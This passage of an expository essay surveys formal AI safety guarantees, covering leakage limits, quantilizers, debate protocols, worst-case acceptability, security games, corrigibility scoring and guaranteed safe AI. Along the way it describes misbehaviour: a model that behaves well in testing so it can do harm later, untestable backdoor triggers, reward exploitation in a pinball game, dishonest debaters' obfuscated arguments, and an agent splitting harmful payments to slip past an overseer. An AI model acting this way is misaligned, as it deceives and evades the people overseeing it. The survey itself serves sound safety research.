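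Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, therefore limited the comparison to harmful information. Their *inferential adversary* wants the answer to a forbidden question and may ask the model a series of questions that each look innocent. They measure what the adversary gains from its belief in a forbidden answer before the conversation, p, and afterwards, q. The leakage is

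q × ln(q/p).

The leakage is 1.98 if the adversary's belief rises from 10 to 90 per cent but only 0.02 if it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent, although both are ninefold increases.

A system meets their condition if its expected leakage is at most ε for every set of k questions and every starting belief in a given collection. As in differential privacy, the limit applies to the risk the system adds. But someone has to list the forbidden questions, the forbidden answers to each, and the beliefs attackers might start with, and the condition doesn't protect against harms missing from the list. Limiting everything the adversary learns would remove the need to list forbidden answers, but then a system would fail whenever it convinced an attacker of something harmless.

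The guarantee also composes less well than differential privacy. If a system limits the leakage from each question to ε, the total leakage from k questions is at most kε plus a term that depends on how the answers are related. This bound is proved only for questions fixed in advance, but a real attacker can read each answer before choosing the next question.

Glukhov and colleagues showed that a system can meet the condition by giving the model's real answer with some probability and otherwise returning an empty reply. Suppose the most revealing answer would raise an attacker's belief from 25 to 80 per cent, a leakage of 0.93. To keep ε at 0.1 for one question, the system can answer only about 11 per cent of the time, even for honest users. An attacker who asks the same question twenty times still has a 90 per cent chance of getting a real answer. To keep the total leakage at 0.1 over twenty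 questions, the system can answer only about one question in 190, even if the extra term is zero.

Glukhov and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any system that meets the condition can help harmless users. A user whose question is the same as the attacker's can learn at most ε, plus any information that makes the attacker more confident of permitted answers. The limit is looser for users with different questions. A tourist asking about trains may lose nothing, while a toxicologist who needs to know how a poison works may get almost no help.

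### When the model is the adversary

A proof of security requires both a specification and an honest algorithm that somebody wrote down. The proofs for Laplace noise and for Goldwasser and Micali's encryption both start from such an algorithm. Nobody wrote the rules by which a language model produces its answers. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs score well, and even with every parameter, developers cannot derive how the model will respond to each new prompt. Google could prove a privacy guarantee for VaultGemma because people wrote its training procedure.

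The model may also be the adversary. Villa and colleagues define security as protection against malicious actors "other than the model itself", and treat harm from the model's own failings as a safety matter. The attackers in their games tamper with the training data, the context or the prompt. Semantic security similarly assumes that the sender and receiver are honest and the eavesdropper is the only adversary. A model that behaved well during testing in order to do harm later would not be an attacker in either kind of game.

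Cryptographers can deal with dishonest participants as long as somebody in the protocol is honest. An interactive proof allows any prover because the verifier is honest and follows a short published program. Schneider's monitor likewise does not depend on the program's intentions, provided it is isolated so that the program cannot tamper with it. A developer could use an AI model as the prover or the monitored program without understanding how the model works, but the verifier or monitor would still need an exact rule for what to accept. Software that checks mathematical proofs has such a rule, but nobody has one for judging advice about whether to change jobs.

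## Alignment properties stated against worst-case adversaries, 2016–2026

People who give an AI system a goal usually leave something out. A program told to make money on the stock market has no reason to avoid crashing the market unless its goal includes one. The example comes from *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s announcement of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor. Her paper, presented in 2016, proposed a way to limit the damage from such omissions without listing them.

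### Choosing from the top tenth

Taylor's *quantilizer* starts from a distribution D of actions that people trust, such as the trades human traders make. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the stated goal, keeps the top fraction q of D by probability (the top tenth if q = 0.1), and picks among those at random, in proportion to D.

Her theorem is that for every non-negative cost function c, including any cost the goal left out, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of acting according to D. This follows because the quantilizer never picks an action below the cut-off and picks each action above it 1/q times as often as D does. So for every action a, its probability Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over all actions gives the theorem.

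Suppose one in 1,000 of the plans human traders might follow would crash the market and do €1 billion of damage, and the others would do none. Imitating a human trader has an expected cost of €1 million. If the disastrous plan is also very profitable, a 0.1-quantilizer picks it one time in 100, for an expected cost of €10 million. A program that always picks the most profitable plan may crash the market every time.

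No rule with the same guarantee can score higher on the goal than a quantilizer. The guarantee must hold for every cost function, including one that puts all the cost on a single action, so the rule cannot pick any action more than 1/q times as often as the trusted behaviour D does. The best score under that cap comes from raising the probabilities of the best actions to the cap and dropping the rest, which is what a quantilizer does. The same inequality defines a near access-free model, with the safe model in place of D and 2ᵏ in place of 1/q.

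A quantilizer's risk bound multiplies over several steps. Suppose harm occurs only if an agent takes three particular actions in a row, and a person would take each with probability 1 in 100. The person then takes all three one time in a million. If each action ranks in the top tenth at its step, a 0.1-quantilizer takes each one time in ten and all three one time in 1,000, so the risk is 1,000 times as high. In differential privacy, positive and negative privacy losses partly cancel over many releases, but nothing cancels here because the quantilizer is exactly ten times as likely as the person to take any action above the cut-off.

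The factor stays at 10 if each step has a separate cost and no step affects a later one. Otherwise, keeping the total factor at 10 requires a q of about 0.46 at each step over three steps, and about 0.98 over 100 steps. At 0.98, the agent can discard only the worst 2 per cent of its options each time, so it does little more than imitate people. Applying the rule once to whole plans avoids this, but it requires a trusted distribution of whole plans.

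### Where the quantilizer's promise fails

The theorem assumes that costs are never negative. If the goal also leaves out benefits, large harms and large benefits can cancel, so that D looks harmless on average even though the top half of the actions contains only the harmful ones. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that if the hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only exact imitation of D has any guarantee.

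Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks, giving learning programs a goal that differed from the one he cared about. In a pinball game, the program that maximized its score trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it collected points indefinitely. Programs trained to maximize the stated goal exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better on the goal Carey cared about. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in a task with a hopping robot. It did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task that met the conditions of Taylor's theorem. Even in pinball the theorem did not strictly apply, because the programs had only learned approximations of the quantilizer from samples of human play.

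The trusted distribution is the harder requirement. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that nobody knows how to write one down. A developer could train a language model on human writing and ask it to answer as a good person would, but the model might imitate someone who only believes he is good. Asking for more capable answers, or choosing from a smaller top fraction, moves the system further from behaviour people have reason to trust. One reader replied that quantilizers should be compared with systems that maximize a goal, not with the language models they sample from. By that comparison, Taylor's theorem is an improvement, provided D is safe.

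### Debate as a proof system

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that people could judge answers too complicated for them to check by having two AI systems argue about them. If the debaters disagree about the result of a million-step computation, one states what the computer's memory contains after step 500,000, and the other says which half contains the mistake. After 20 rounds of halving, only one step is left, and the judge checks it. If the result is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, so an honest opponent can always choose correctly.

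Irving and his colleagues proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. A judge who reads a single argument can check only claims in NP, which theorists believe is a much smaller class. Like the soundness of an interactive proof, the result holds against every dishonest debater, but it relies on an honest opponent to expose false claims, whereas an interactive proof relies on the verifier's random challenges.

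Real debaters do not play perfectly. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that N, the product of two huge primes, is itself prime. It divides the numbers between 1 and N into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent can quickly test that N is not prime, so it knows at least one of the ten claims is false. But finding out which one means factoring N, the hard problem that RSA depends on. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that debaters ran into such *obfuscated arguments* in practice.

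In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a protocol in which an honest debater can always win with a feasible amount of computation. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. A program's author, for example, would have to explain every part of the code in advance, not just the parts an opponent challenges.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave the two debaters different jobs:

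1. The *prover* answers the question, and the *estimator* says how likely it thinks a "yes" is.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the possible answers to the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the claim, the prover gains points in proportion to the gap if it predicted the right direction, and loses them if it predicted the wrong one.
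4. The prover chooses a subclaim, and they repeat the process until a person can judge the remaining claim directly.

In the ten-range example, the estimator can call each claim 90 per cent likely. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover repeats this with ten smaller ranges, the next estimate is off by about 0.01. The prover gains almost nothing unless it can point to a particular error.

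### What the debate theorem promises

The guarantee depends on how *stable* the prover's argument is. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of a set of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most of the studies find this has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are. In a chain of reasoning that needs every link, ρ equals the number of links.

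Let d be the number of times the debaters split a claim, and let R stand for ρ multiplied by itself d + 1 times. The theorem has two parts:

- *Completeness*: if the prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable, it can expect a payoff of at least 1/R on nearly all questions, against any estimator.
- *Soundness*: for every prover, there is an estimator with only moderately more computing power that limits the prover's average payoff to s/R + η, where s is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power.

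With ρ = 4 and d = 2, R is 64. An honest prover has an expected reward of at least 0.0156, while one that is right 70 per cent of the time can be limited to 0.0109 + η. The honest prover therefore has the higher expected reward if η is below about 0.0047. Soundness does not require stable arguments, so a prover with a correct but unstable argument may lose.

Each further split divides the payoffs by ρ, so η has to shrink by the same factor, and the estimator's computation grows as 1/η². With ρ = 4, each split therefore multiplies the computation by 16, and debate saves work over checking the full argument only if each split produces more than 16 subclaims. But the bound on the estimator's computation also grows eightfold with each extra subclaim, which is a factor of about 280 trillion for 16 subclaims. These are upper limits from the proof, and a trained estimator might need much less, but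 the theorem does not guarantee this.

This theorem orders its quantifiers differently from an interactive proof, in which one verifier resists every prover. The rules of the debate are fixed, but the estimator can be different for each prover, and its construction uses the prover itself. The guarantee therefore depends on training finding an estimator that suits the current prover.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use human judgement as the specification. They model it as an oracle that answers any simple question in one step, and they define the correct answer to a hard question in terms of the oracle's answers. If people consistently misjudge some kind of simple question, debate will reliably reward the conclusions that follow from their mistake.

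As with OAEP, the first published proof was wrong. An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, but the proof needed the separate probability of each subclaim. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and the repaired theorem appears in a July 2026 version that lists them as authors.

### Acceptable on every input

The debate theorem concerns averages over questions like those in training. A system that is right 99.9 per cent of the time could still be wrong in the cases that matter most. Christiano therefore proposed that a system should both do well on average and behave *acceptably* on every input. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger developed this into a training method in which an adversary looks for inputs that make the system behave unacceptably.

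An adversary might not be able to produce an input that makes a system misbehave, even if one exists. Suppose a system misbehaves only when it sees the prime factors of a certain 2,048-bit number. Nobody can find the factors, so no test will trigger the misbehaviour, but the system will misbehave once someone publishes them. In Hubinger's version of adversarial training, the adversary only has to describe the input, for example as "a message that contains the factors". An overseer then estimates how likely the input is and how likely the system is to misbehave on receiving it. The second estimate requires understanding the system's internal workings, and Hubinger presented the method as a reason to develop better tools for that.

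Acceptability covers all inputs, as a security definition covers all adversaries, but Christiano and Hubinger left "acceptable" undefined and relied on an overseer to recognize failures. A series of acceptable actions can also be unacceptable as a whole. For example, an agent could empty an account through a hundred small payments, each acceptable on its own. To rule this out, the overseer has to judge whole courses of action, which is harder than judging single actions.

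### Security games for learning systems

Villa and colleagues similarly left their predicate φ open, but they defined the attacker more exactly. Their games specify which kinds of tampering it may use and whether it can see the model's parameters. They also exclude trivial wins, such as training a model on the claim that elephants can fly and then getting it to repeat the claim.

Their games come with a theorem about combining two models. One proposes an answer, and the other accepts it or replaces it with an empty one. If the first model meets the definition for one requirement, such as being helpful, and the second meets it for recognizing whether an answer satisfies another, such as being harmless, the pair meets the definition for both. Designers could then work on the two requirements separately, as cryptographers do with secrecy and integrity. But an empty answer is rarely helpful,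 so the pair is useful only if the second model seldom has to reject what the first proposes.

Villa and colleagues expect the checker to be about as complex as the model it checks. In 2025, Sarah Ball, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved under cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, no efficient filter outside the model can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### An agent that lets people switch it off

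*Corrigibility* means that an AI system does not resist when its operators correct it or shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Aran Nayebi, 2025) formalizes this property with an agent that has five separate scores, for deferring to people, keeping its off-switch usable, telling the truth, having little unintended impact, and doing its task. The scores are weighted so unequally that no gain on a lower-priority score can make up for a loss on a higher-priority one.

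Suppose that ignoring an order to stop lowers the deference score by at least 1, that this score has a weight of 1,000, and that all the other scores together can add at most 500 to the total. Ignoring the order then lowers the total score in every task, because the reward for the task has a ceiling.

Nayebi first proved that such an agent defers to a person in a game where each knows things the other does not. He then extended the guarantee to agents that act over many steps, create other agents, and have scores learned with small errors. But an error that is small on average can be large on a rare input, and an agent searching for high scores may find that input. The guarantee also requires someone to define deference, truthfulness and impact.

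He also considered attackers who modify the agent. No algorithm can decide, for every modified agent, whether it will ever break the rules, because such an algorithm would solve Turing's halting problem. An efficient randomized algorithm can estimate the risk over a fixed number of steps, and a developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show outsiders the result without revealing the agent.

### Guaranteed safe AI

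David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues argued in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that developers should write the specifications that AI systems lack. They considered testing too weak for systems that could do great harm, because tests reveal failures only in the situations that testers try. Their framework has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model. The proof could also establish a limit on the probability of failure.

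The table compares what each proposal covers and what it leaves people to supply.

| Proposal | Covers every… | People must supply | Does the guarantee combine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Non-negative cost | A trusted distribution of actions | Yes, but risk factors can multiply at each step |
| Prover–estimator debate | Prover in a given class | Correct judgement of simple claims | Yes, but each further split costs more computation |
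| Worst-case acceptability | Input | The meaning of "acceptable" | Only if the overseer judges whole courses of action |
| Security games for AI | Efficient attacker with stated access | The predicate φ | Yes, for a proposer and a checker |
| Formal corrigibility | Task with a limited reward | The scores | Yes, over many steps, if the scores are nearly right |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Situation the world model allows | The world model and the specification | Only if the world model includes the other systems |

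Critics have focused on the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs are about symbols, and that strong guarantees about the physical world would need models and measurements far more detailed than anyone can expect to have soon. Proving that a new molecule will not harm people, for example, would require a reliable model of the human body.

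This objection is strong against a proof that a general-purpose assistant will never cause harm, but weaker for narrow tasks, where engineers already have good models and can allow for what they do not know. For example, a proof that a controller never lets a tank overflow can assume the worst pump reliability the manufacturers report and the heaviest rain on record. The result holds as long as conditions are no worse than that, so someone still has to check for worn pumps and heavier rain.
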